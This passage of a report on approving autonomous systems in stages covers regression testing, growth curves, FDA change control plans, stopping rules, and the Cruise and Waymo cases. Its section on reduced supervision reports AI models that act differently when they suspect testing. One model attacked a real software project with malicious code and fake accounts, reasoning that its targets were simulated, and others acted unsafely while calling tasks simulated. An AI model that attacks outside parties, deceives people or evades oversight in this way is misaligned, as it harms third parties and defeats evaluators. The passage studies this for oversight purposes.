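After an update, developers usually start with regression testing, which means repeating old tests. The Department of Defense's definition also includes tests of nonfunctional properties, which could cover response time. Staged fielding provides a growing supply of test cases. Evaluators can run a new version of the fighter's recogniser on the sensor data from every earlier flight, and they have already established many of the right answers. They should withhold some flights' data from the developers, since software may do well on cases it was trained on but badly on others.

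Regression tests are much better at showing that old abilities still work than at finding new faults. Suppose an update removes an error that occurred in 1 case in 2,000 and introduces one that occurs in 1 case in 1,000. A suite of 500 ordinary cases would miss the new error about 61 percent of the time, and the developers would then probably believe they had improved the system.

An assessor may still have good reason to think a new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues describe several such cases. The new version may come from a better development process, be the old version with known defects removed, or include an added independent safety monitor that can act by itself. The argument is usually strongest for an added monitor, since it normally leaves fewer situations in which the system can fail dangerously. Bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, so an assessor's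 confidence in a fix should depend on how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable.

Even a small risk from each update adds up over many updates. If 2 of a developer's last 50 updates made the system worse, an assessor might be 96 percent confident that the next one won't. But if the developer releases 26 updates a year, the chance that none of them makes the system worse would be only 35 percent.

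Salako and colleagues also found that beliefs that sound alike can support quite different claims. Confidence in a better development process applies to its products in general. The old version could still be unusually good and the new one unusually bad, and a long clean record for the old version makes it more likely that the old version was unusually good. An assessor can claim more if the evidence shows that the fix is unlikely to have made the system worse, however reliable the old version was.

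More of the earlier evidence can carry over to new software if the runtime monitor stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests that if a simple monitor prevents most dangerous failures, the failure rate of the whole vehicle may stay roughly constant while its learned software changes. The paper treats this only as a first approximation, because new software can fail in new ways, and the monitor may catch those less reliably.

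### Growth curves

Developers generally expect each version to be better than the last, and a reliability growth curve shows how fast a system is improving. The Department of Defense recommends plotting measures such as major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, and using the trend to predict future performance.

A common form of the curve gives the total number of failures after *t* flights as

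*N*(*t*) = *λt*^*β*

where *λ* sets the scale and *β* the trend. If *β* is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate, and if it is lower, they become rarer. Suppose controllers have had to correct the fighter 20 times in its first 100 flights and 40 times in its first 400. Dividing the second total by the first gives 2 = 4^*β*, so *β* is 0.5, and *λ* must then be 2. The curve is *N*(*t*) = 2√*t*. Its slope, 1/√*t*, is the current rate of corrections, which is 1 in 20 flights after 400 flights. The rate should reach 1 in 100 after 10,000 flights.

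The guidebook warns against imprecise estimates of the parameters. Just four more corrections in the first 400 flights, 44 in total, would make *β* about 0.57, and the system would then need about 28,000 flights to reach 1 in 100. The guidebook also warns against choosing an unsuitable model, violating its assumptions and using simple models for complex systems. A smooth curve, for example, assumes that improvement will continue in the same way, but developers often fix the easy faults first. Most models also ignore changes in the environment, so moving the aircraft to an easier range would look like progress.

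A growth curve can help a programme plan its budget or notice that improvement has stalled, but it is a poor basis for approval. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* rejects safety claims that simply extrapolate the falling rate at which human drivers take over from self-driving cars. The trend covers a series of versions, but the authority has to approve a particular version, which may be worse than the one before it. Takeovers can also become rarer because drivers are paying less attention.

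### Approving changes in advance

If every update needs a new approval, developers may delay useful fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the agency reviews both. The manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission for each.

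The agency introduced the idea in a 2019 white paper and issued final guidance in December 2024, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts, shown here with invented entries for software that looks for strokes on brain scans.

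| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the software on images from new models of scanner |
| Method for developing, checking and introducing them | Test each version on 2,000 scans that the developers have never seen; release it only if it misses no more strokes than the approved version |
| Assessment of their impact | Retraining could make the software worse on older scanners, so report those results separately |

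A plan does not cover every change a manufacturer may later want to make, and the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Regulators elsewhere may also adopt such plans. In August 2026, an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for doing so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and drafting advice on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

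The approach would work well in staged fielding for routine changes to one component. An authority could let the fighter's developers retrain its recogniser under agreed tests, but still require a new decision before the aircraft does anything new. Such a plan would have filled a gap in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which did not tie the approval to a software version.

The authority approves a test here before anyone has seen the results, so a weak test will let weak versions through. Small losses can also add up. If each update may be half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by five points without any of them breaking the rule. The plan should therefore require every new version to be compared with the one the authority originally approved.

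### Less supervision

An authority that removes a supervisor usually assumes that the machine will keep making the same decisions. This is reasonable for a simple brake controller, which has no information about who is watching. But a capable AI system may work out from its instructions or surroundings that people are testing it, and act differently.

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error on 1 in 10,000 flights that it classifies as observed and on 1 in 100 that it does not. If it classifies 90 percent of supervised flights as observed, its error rate under supervision is about 1 in 900. If it classifies only 10 percent of unsupervised flights as observed, its error rate without supervision is about 1 in 110. More supervised flights would only make the estimate of the supervised rate more precise.

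In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published relevant evidence in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In July, AISI had been testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. It described the people it was targeting as "personas" and often reasoned that they were simulated.

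In the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools. They inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person into the model's summary of its own earlier work. With about four of these, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model's belief that its target was simulated therefore does not seem to explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task.

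The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1 percent or fewer. The later models also mentioned much more often that their conduct might be being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or had become better at recognising the test.

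Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), OpenAI's model attacked in 32 percent of runs and stated in 89 percent that its tools were returning made-up results. However, it often called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another, so its stated belief may have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour should count for less when the model suspects a test.

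The institute's experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks performed by software agents, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to physical systems. A neural network trained only to steer probably has no concept of a test, although its performance may still depend on conditions that happen to accompany supervision, such as better weather or lower speed. The findings matter more for machines in which a general-purpose model plans the actions. Alt found signs that a model suspected a test in 6 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it controlled the simulated robot and its reasoning was visible, compared with 19 percent when it gave single answers. Over all settings, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39 percent of the others. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they voiced suspicion.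 This is only a correlation, since more obvious hazards may have prompted both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model remarked that it was in a simulated evaluation but still poured bleach into acid.

There is some evidence of the effect in simulated robots, but none cited here comes from a physical machine that people had stopped supervising. An authority should treat the effect as a real possibility for systems built on general-purpose models, and check for it before supervision ends.

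One way to carry evidence over is to make tests resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared real use of the model GPT-5.2 with simulated use and with traditional hand-made tests. On three measures of whether the model thought it was being tested, the rate in simulated use was within 2.6 times the rate in real use, much closer than the rate in the traditional safety tests. Realistic tests are easier to build for text than for a robot, whose simulator has to imitate cameras, physics and other people.

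In the field, testers can vary what the machine is told while keeping the actual protection the same. On randomly chosen flights, they could tell the fighter that no controller is connected, while one keeps watching and can still recall it. If the fighter made an error on 1 in 110 such flights, a run of 300 would have about a 94 percent chance of revealing at least one. The recorder and runtime monitor should stay on for every flight, so that the system cannot use them to tell which flights are supervised. A sufficiently capable system may still detect that the message is false, so a run without errors limits the risk only to the extent that the system accepted the message as true.

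## Pausing, narrowing or withdrawing an approval

Widening a system's scope can turn out to be a mistake, even when done carefully, and a safe task can become dangerous when conditions change. The authority then has to lower the risk it permits, which it can usually do without ending the whole programme.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Signals that should trigger it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
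| Restore supervision | Near misses or monitor interventions become more frequent, and a human would have time to prevent harm | People who still practise the task |
| Shrink the operating domain | Failures cluster in one place, kind of weather or time of day, or conditions there have changed | A way to recognise those conditions before the machine meets them |
| Return to an earlier software version | The failures began with an update | An earlier version that still works with the current maps and hardware |
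| Suspend the task | A serious mishap has no known cause, the record reaches a stopping limit, or data are missing | Another way to do the work in the meantime |
| Withdraw the approval | Nobody can correct the fault, or the approval relied on false information | A new application if the developer wants to return |

If the hypothetical fighter misidentifies objects mostly in fog, the authority can forbid flights in fog. If the errors began when developers retrained its recogniser, engineers can reload the old version, though this also brings back any faults that the retraining had fixed. Both responses depend on knowing the cause. When nobody knows it, it is safer to suspend the task first and relax the restriction as investigators learn more.

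Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, narrowed its operating domain on the same day as a single near miss. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road on 20 April and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo responded by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It did not yet have a final software fix when it filed the report in May.

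Waymo restricted freeway driving twice that spring. In April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers had identified and dealt with the root causes. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

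The April measures addressed closures, but the May failures came from how the software recognised construction zones and weighed them against other hazards. The condition for lifting a restriction should therefore refer to the cause of the failures, because fixing one version of a problem may not fix another.

Conditions can also change without any failure by the machine. Civilian flights might return to the fighter's test range, or an enemy might start using a new kind of radar. Under California's rules of April 2026, local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what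 weather it drives, and companies must report hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles. A regulator that can impose such limits can act on weaker evidence than one that can only ban a whole service.

### A stopping rule fixed in advance

Some kinds of failure justify action after a single occurrence. For others, the authority has to decide how many are too many, and it should do so before the first one happens.

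Suppose the approving authority considers 1 mishap in 10,000 missions acceptable and 1 in 1,000 unacceptable. It will tolerate a 5 percent chance each of stopping a machine with the acceptable rate and of widening the task of a machine with the unacceptable rate. A sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, turns these figures into limits that evaluators can check after every mission.

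The test compares how likely the record would be at each of the two rates. A mishap is ten times as likely at the unacceptable rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 10. A clean mission is slightly less likely at that rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.999 ÷ 0.9999, or about 0.9991. The ratio starts at 1. The authority stops the task if the ratio reaches 19, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, and may widen it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a running score:

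score = 2.303 × mishaps − 0.0009005 × clean missions

The limits are then +2.944 for stopping and −2.944 for widening. Each clean mission lowers the score by 0.0009005, so with no mishaps it reaches the lower limit after about 3,270 missions. Each mishap adds 2.303, which takes about 2,560 more clean missions to cancel. Two mishaps add 4.605, which takes the score over the upper limit unless at least about 1,845 clean missions have already lowered it.

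| Mishaps so far | Stop if the latest came within the first | Otherwise, widen after a total of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,270 missions |
| 1 | – | 5,830 missions |
| 2 | 1,845 missions | 8,385 missions |
| 3 | 4,400 missions | 10,940 missions |

The task continues unchanged while the score is between the limits. In practice, this rule stops a machine with the acceptable mishap rate only about 2 percent of the time, because each mishap raises the score so much that it usually overshoots the upper limit. The rule passes a machine with the unacceptable rate about 5 percent of the time.

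By the rule of three, 3,270 clean missions support a limit of only about 1 in 1,090, so a pass does not show that the machine has reached 1 in 10,000. A machine with a true rate of 1 in 2,500 would pass slightly more often than not. If the authority finds that rate unacceptable too, it should test 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 2,500, which takes about 9,800 clean missions. Both the test and the rule of three assume that missions are independent and that the software and conditions do not change.

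Checking the record repeatedly without such a rule gives a bad machine extra chances to pass. Suppose the authority will widen the task as soon as the ordinary 95 percent upper limit on the mishap rate falls to 1 in 1,000. That can happen after about 3,000 missions with no mishaps, 4,750 with one, 6,300 with two, 7,750 with three or 9,150 with four. If evaluators check only once, at one of these points chosen beforehand, a machine with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing. If they check at all five, its chance of passing at least once is about 12 percent, and the chance keeps growing with more checks. The sequential test avoids this because its limits account for a check after every mission.

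Near misses can provide an earlier warning. If a machine has ten near misses for every mishap, evaluators can test a near-miss rate of 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 100, which takes only about 325 clean missions. But Bishop and colleagues noted that it is difficult to know how such indicators relate to actual safety. A software update might halve hard-braking events by making the car brake later, which could make collisions more likely. Evaluators therefore have good reason to pause an approval when near misses rise, but less reason to widen it when they fall.

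### The first mishap

A machine that exactly meets a target of 1 mishap in 10,000 missions still has about a 10 percent chance of a mishap in its first 1,000 missions. Withdrawing every approval after the first mishap would therefore remove some machines that meet the target.

An early mishap is still evidence of a problem, because a machine with an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000 missions has a 63 percent chance of at least one mishap in its first 1,000. Suppose evaluators are 90 percent confident that their machine has the acceptable rate and assign the other 10 percent to the unacceptable one. If the first mishap comes on mission 1,000, that record is about four times as likely at the unacceptable rate, and their confidence should fall to about 69 percent. If it comes around mission 2,560, the earlier clean missions offset the mishap and their confidence should stay at 90 percent.

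In the conservative calculation behind the confidence horizon, one mishap removes all guaranteed confidence. The effect is smaller here because these evaluators have ruled out any mishap rate higher than 1 in 1,000.

The sequential test allows the task to continue after one mishap, but an authority should still pause it if the harm was serious. The cause of a mishap is usually more informative than the number of mishaps. A burst tyre on one car may be little evidence of a problem in the rest of the fleet, but a software fault is present in every car that runs the same version. The seven Waymo cars that entered the construction lanes are an example of a shared software fault, and evaluators would be wrong to treat them as seven independent mishaps or as a chance event affecting one car.

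The first mishap an authority hears about may not be the first to occur. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report of one Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week. Based on that mileage and its discussions with the company, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

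### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, one collided with a fire engine, injuring the taxi's passenger. The California DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night (Hull, 2023). This reduced the total risk while officials investigated, but each journey remained as risky as before.

On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her, then stopped. With the woman still underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour. An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is normally a sensible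 fail-safe, but here it could cause further injury.

DMV officials met Cruise the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that it had moved again. They learned this from another government agency and received the rest of the footage on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for commercial service because it had determined that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

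A separate order from California DMV (2023) suspended the permit for driverless testing. The car in the crash was not operating under that permit, but officials reasoned that Cruise's test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same way. California had now suspended two driverless tasks, but it left the permit for testing with a safety driver in force (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies before it could resume driverless operation.

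Cruise also gave federal officials an incomplete account of the crash. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a call with NHTSA the morning after the crash. Cruise employees gave a summary that left out the dragging, and technical problems kept that part of the video from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the form required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the written account in its ten-day report. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

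Cruise had earlier published a more sympathetic account by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The lawyers concluded that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings. Staff had meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers found no proof that anyone intended to mislead officials in those briefings, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings. This account may well explain the briefings, but it does little to excuse leaving the dragging out of the written reports, which didn't depend on an internet connection.

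The omission may have damaged the approval more than the crash did. A developer can correct a faulty collision classifier, but the authority then has to rely on the developer's records to judge the fix. The missing footage also delayed California's response. The DMV acted 11 days after it received the full video and 22 days after the crash. If the car had sent its log directly to the DMV, officials would not have depended on Cruise's employees to tell them about the second movement.

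### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. The software already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, it could wrongly detect that a waiting car was blocking the school bus and make the car drive on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before, so testing the new prediction method alone could easily have missed it.

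Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, which happened on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour. The recall it filed on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

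Given the cause, Waymo could have returned to the previous release during those eight weeks, or kept its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. The recall report describes the software fix but neither step.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to narrow its operations. Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on behalf of NHTSA on 24 November 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, that the district had documented 19 violations and wanted the cars to stop operating at common pick-up and drop-off times. She asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. A Waymo car was still driving in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, as children boarded a bus.

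That car stopped correctly and then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix for the car's reasoning could not have prevented this failure, because it came from the human check. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the behaviour was not unique to Waymo. But if a company gives hundreds of assistants the same unclear view or poor training, they may all make the same mistake.

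By late January, the district had counted 23 violations, some of them after the recall, and it again asked Waymo to stay away during school runs. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, answered that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). To calculate a failure rate, an authority needs the number of violations as well as the number of encounters. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had sensibly asked for every known violation and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. It also asked what could lead Waymo to ground its fleet or restrict its operation.

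In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

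Eight months without a citation is encouraging, especially since citations were frequent before. It is weaker evidence than eight months without a violation, because someone has to record and report a violation for it to lead to a citation. Schools also close for much of the summer, which leaves fewer opportunities for violations. The incidents after November show that the behaviour continued after Waymo had addressed its first explanation for it. They do not prove that the fix failed at its original purpose, since some may have had other causes, as the one in January did. If Waymo had imposed a limit on school-run hours, it would have been wise to keep it until the violations themselves stopped.

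### Pressures against narrowing

A restriction causes immediate, visible disruption, while the people it saves from harm will never know. Excluding school-run hours from a taxi service's approval, for example, would take taxis away from many people travelling to work. The more people depend on a service, the harder it is to pause, even though their dependence doesn't make it safer. An authority can make pausing easier by requiring a substitute from the start, such as a reserve of human drivers.

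Developers may also argue that a suspension would waste the money they have spent. That money is gone whether or not the machine keeps running, so only future costs and benefits should count. An official who supported the original spending will find this difficult, because a suspension would mean admitting a mistake. Someone with no stake in the programme should therefore decide whether the record has reached a stopping limit.

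Small failures are harder to guard against because people get used to them. After ten harmless violations, the eleventh looks normal, although the earlier ones may have been harmless only because no child was crossing. Evaluators may start to dismiss such events as unusual or too minor to count. If they dismissed half of all mishaps in the sequential test, a machine with the unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 38 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. The authority should therefore have someone outside the programme review any event that evaluators want to exclude.

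Comparison with human drivers can have a similar effect. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. Such figures help in judging how serious a problem is, but an authority that set a stricter limit at approval should not switch to the human average after the machine exceeds that limit.

If companies expect an authority to shut them down after every near miss they report, they have a reason to report fewer. When a company reports a problem promptly and completely, the authority can respond with a narrow restriction, and reserve suspension for failures that are severe, unexplained or concealed.

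## What driverless cars and trucks show about widening in stages

Driverless cars and trucks provide the best public record of staged fielding. Companies must report crashes to the US government, California makes them earn permission in steps, and different companies have widened their operations in different orders.

### California's permits

In California, a company first tests with a safety driver behind the wheel, then without one, and only then opens a public service. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) give the minimum mileage for each step under the April 2026 rules.

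| Before a company can apply to | Ordinary cars | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Open a public service | 50,000 more without one | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Widen an existing service permit | 25,000 more | 10,000 | 250,000 |

The company must drive these miles on public roads throughout the intended operating domain. Truck makers may drive up to four-fifths of theirs in other states if they send California the same reports. An application to open a service also includes a year of data on collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and the company must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain. Robotaxi companies must meet separate requirements set by the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Inside Global Tech.

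The 50,000 test miles are weak evidence of safety by themselves. Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without such a crash. Sidley notes that no other state requires a set number of test miles.

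To log the miles, a company does have to drive in real conditions and hand over records of that driving. But it has to argue for safety mainly through its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The department reviews a description of the safety case and may consult outside experts.

A weakness of the rule for widening a permit is that a company may drive the extra 25,000 miles with a safety driver, even if the service it wants to widen runs without one. Those miles can reveal new hazards, but they don't show how the vehicles perform without a safety driver.

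In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme with different levels depending on whether a human has to be ready to take over. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress in May 2026, would stop states from restricting automated vehicles whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. It could therefore remove California's steps without replacing them with federal ones.

### How Waymo widened its service

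In 2017, Waymo started carrying a few volunteers around the suburbs of Phoenix with an employee at the wheel. It began giving a small group driverless rides in 2019 and opened the driverless service to the public in October 2020. It then expanded to new cities and, much later, to freeways.

| Step | Start | Crash evidence that Waymo published |
|---|---|---|
| Public driverless rides in Phoenix | October 2020 | Later that month: collisions in 6.1 million miles with a human at the wheel and 65,000 without |
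| San Francisco and Los Angeles | 2022 and 2023 | A comparison with human drivers at 7.1 million driverless miles, then regular updates from September 2024 |
| Austin | March 2025 | Detailed Austin figures in December 2025 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | Atlanta figures in June 2026 |
| Freeways, for public riders | November 2025 | None in its comparison, which covers only surface streets |
| Airports | Phoenix in 2022, San José in 2025, San Francisco in 2026 | No separate figures in its comparison |
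| Snow | Not in the cities compared | None, because those cities get no appreciable snow |

Waymo (2025) gives the date of the first regular update. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers the Austin figures, and Waymo (2026) added Atlanta. The service operated in 11 US cities by July 2026, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, but the crash comparison with human drivers still covered only five.

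The figures for Austin and Atlanta therefore appeared nine to twelve months after the public could ride there. Some delay is unavoidable, because a company cannot have a driverless crash record in a city before it drives there. By the end of 2024, before its public launch in Austin, Waymo had driven 555,000 driverless miles there and had two crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought serious enough that somebody might have reported them to the police. That is 3 percent above the human rate, but with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have.

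The decision to open Austin must therefore have relied on other evidence. Waymo says that the crash comparison is a check after deployment and that it judges readiness beforehand through its safety case. Good results in earlier cities make good results in the next one more likely, but outsiders have to take much of the rest of the argument on trust.

Waymo's early growth also went far beyond what its driverless record could support. It drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023, ten times its total for all earlier years. By the confidence-horizon calculation, an authority that wanted 95 percent confidence in a mishap-free year would have needed about 93 percent confidence before counting any driverless miles. Annual mileage kept growing after that, but it fell relative to the miles already driven. It was four times the earlier total in 2024 and about 2.4 times in 2025, based on the 170.7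 million cumulative miles through December reported in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers in the same areas.

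| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Rates per million miles | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human baseline rate.

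Waymo's researchers built that baseline from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For the injury figure, they raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. They made no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

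Differences in the human baseline explain much of the variation between cities in Waymo's reported injury reductions. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and a 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles, although its cars' injury rate was only slightly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles.

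Using a different method, Teoh and colleagues found a much lower human rate for San Francisco, 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Their rate is lower partly because they included Oakland and other surrounding areas and did not add unreported crashes. Their data also cover earlier years. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still about half of theirs, even though it includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the baseline, but Waymo's rate is below both baselines.

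The reductions also differ by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### An independent check

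Teoh and two colleagues examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. During that period, companies had to report even trivial contact, which human drivers seldom report. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all companies, including some with a safety driver aboard, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent and counted both, which made the comparison less favorable to the automated cars.

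Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle at about a tenth of the human rate. They were rear-ended at 0.60 times the human rate, but the interval (0.35 to 1.03) includes 1, which would mean equal rates. The three crashes with cyclists were too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

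This check is valuable because the researchers work outside Waymo and used a different method. It is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo's researchers on guidelines for such studies. Judging a crash from a short description is also subjective, but a few wrong judgements would not remove a difference this large.

### Objections to the comparison

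One objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since some drivers are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses the objection by comparing Waymo with people driving recent cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage than they did and 90 percent fewer for injury. Those drivers could still be drunk or distracted, so how Waymo compares with a careful driver is still unknown.

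Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Waymo answers that its airbags inflate whether or not anybody is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, and the lower rate for crashes of all severities supports it.

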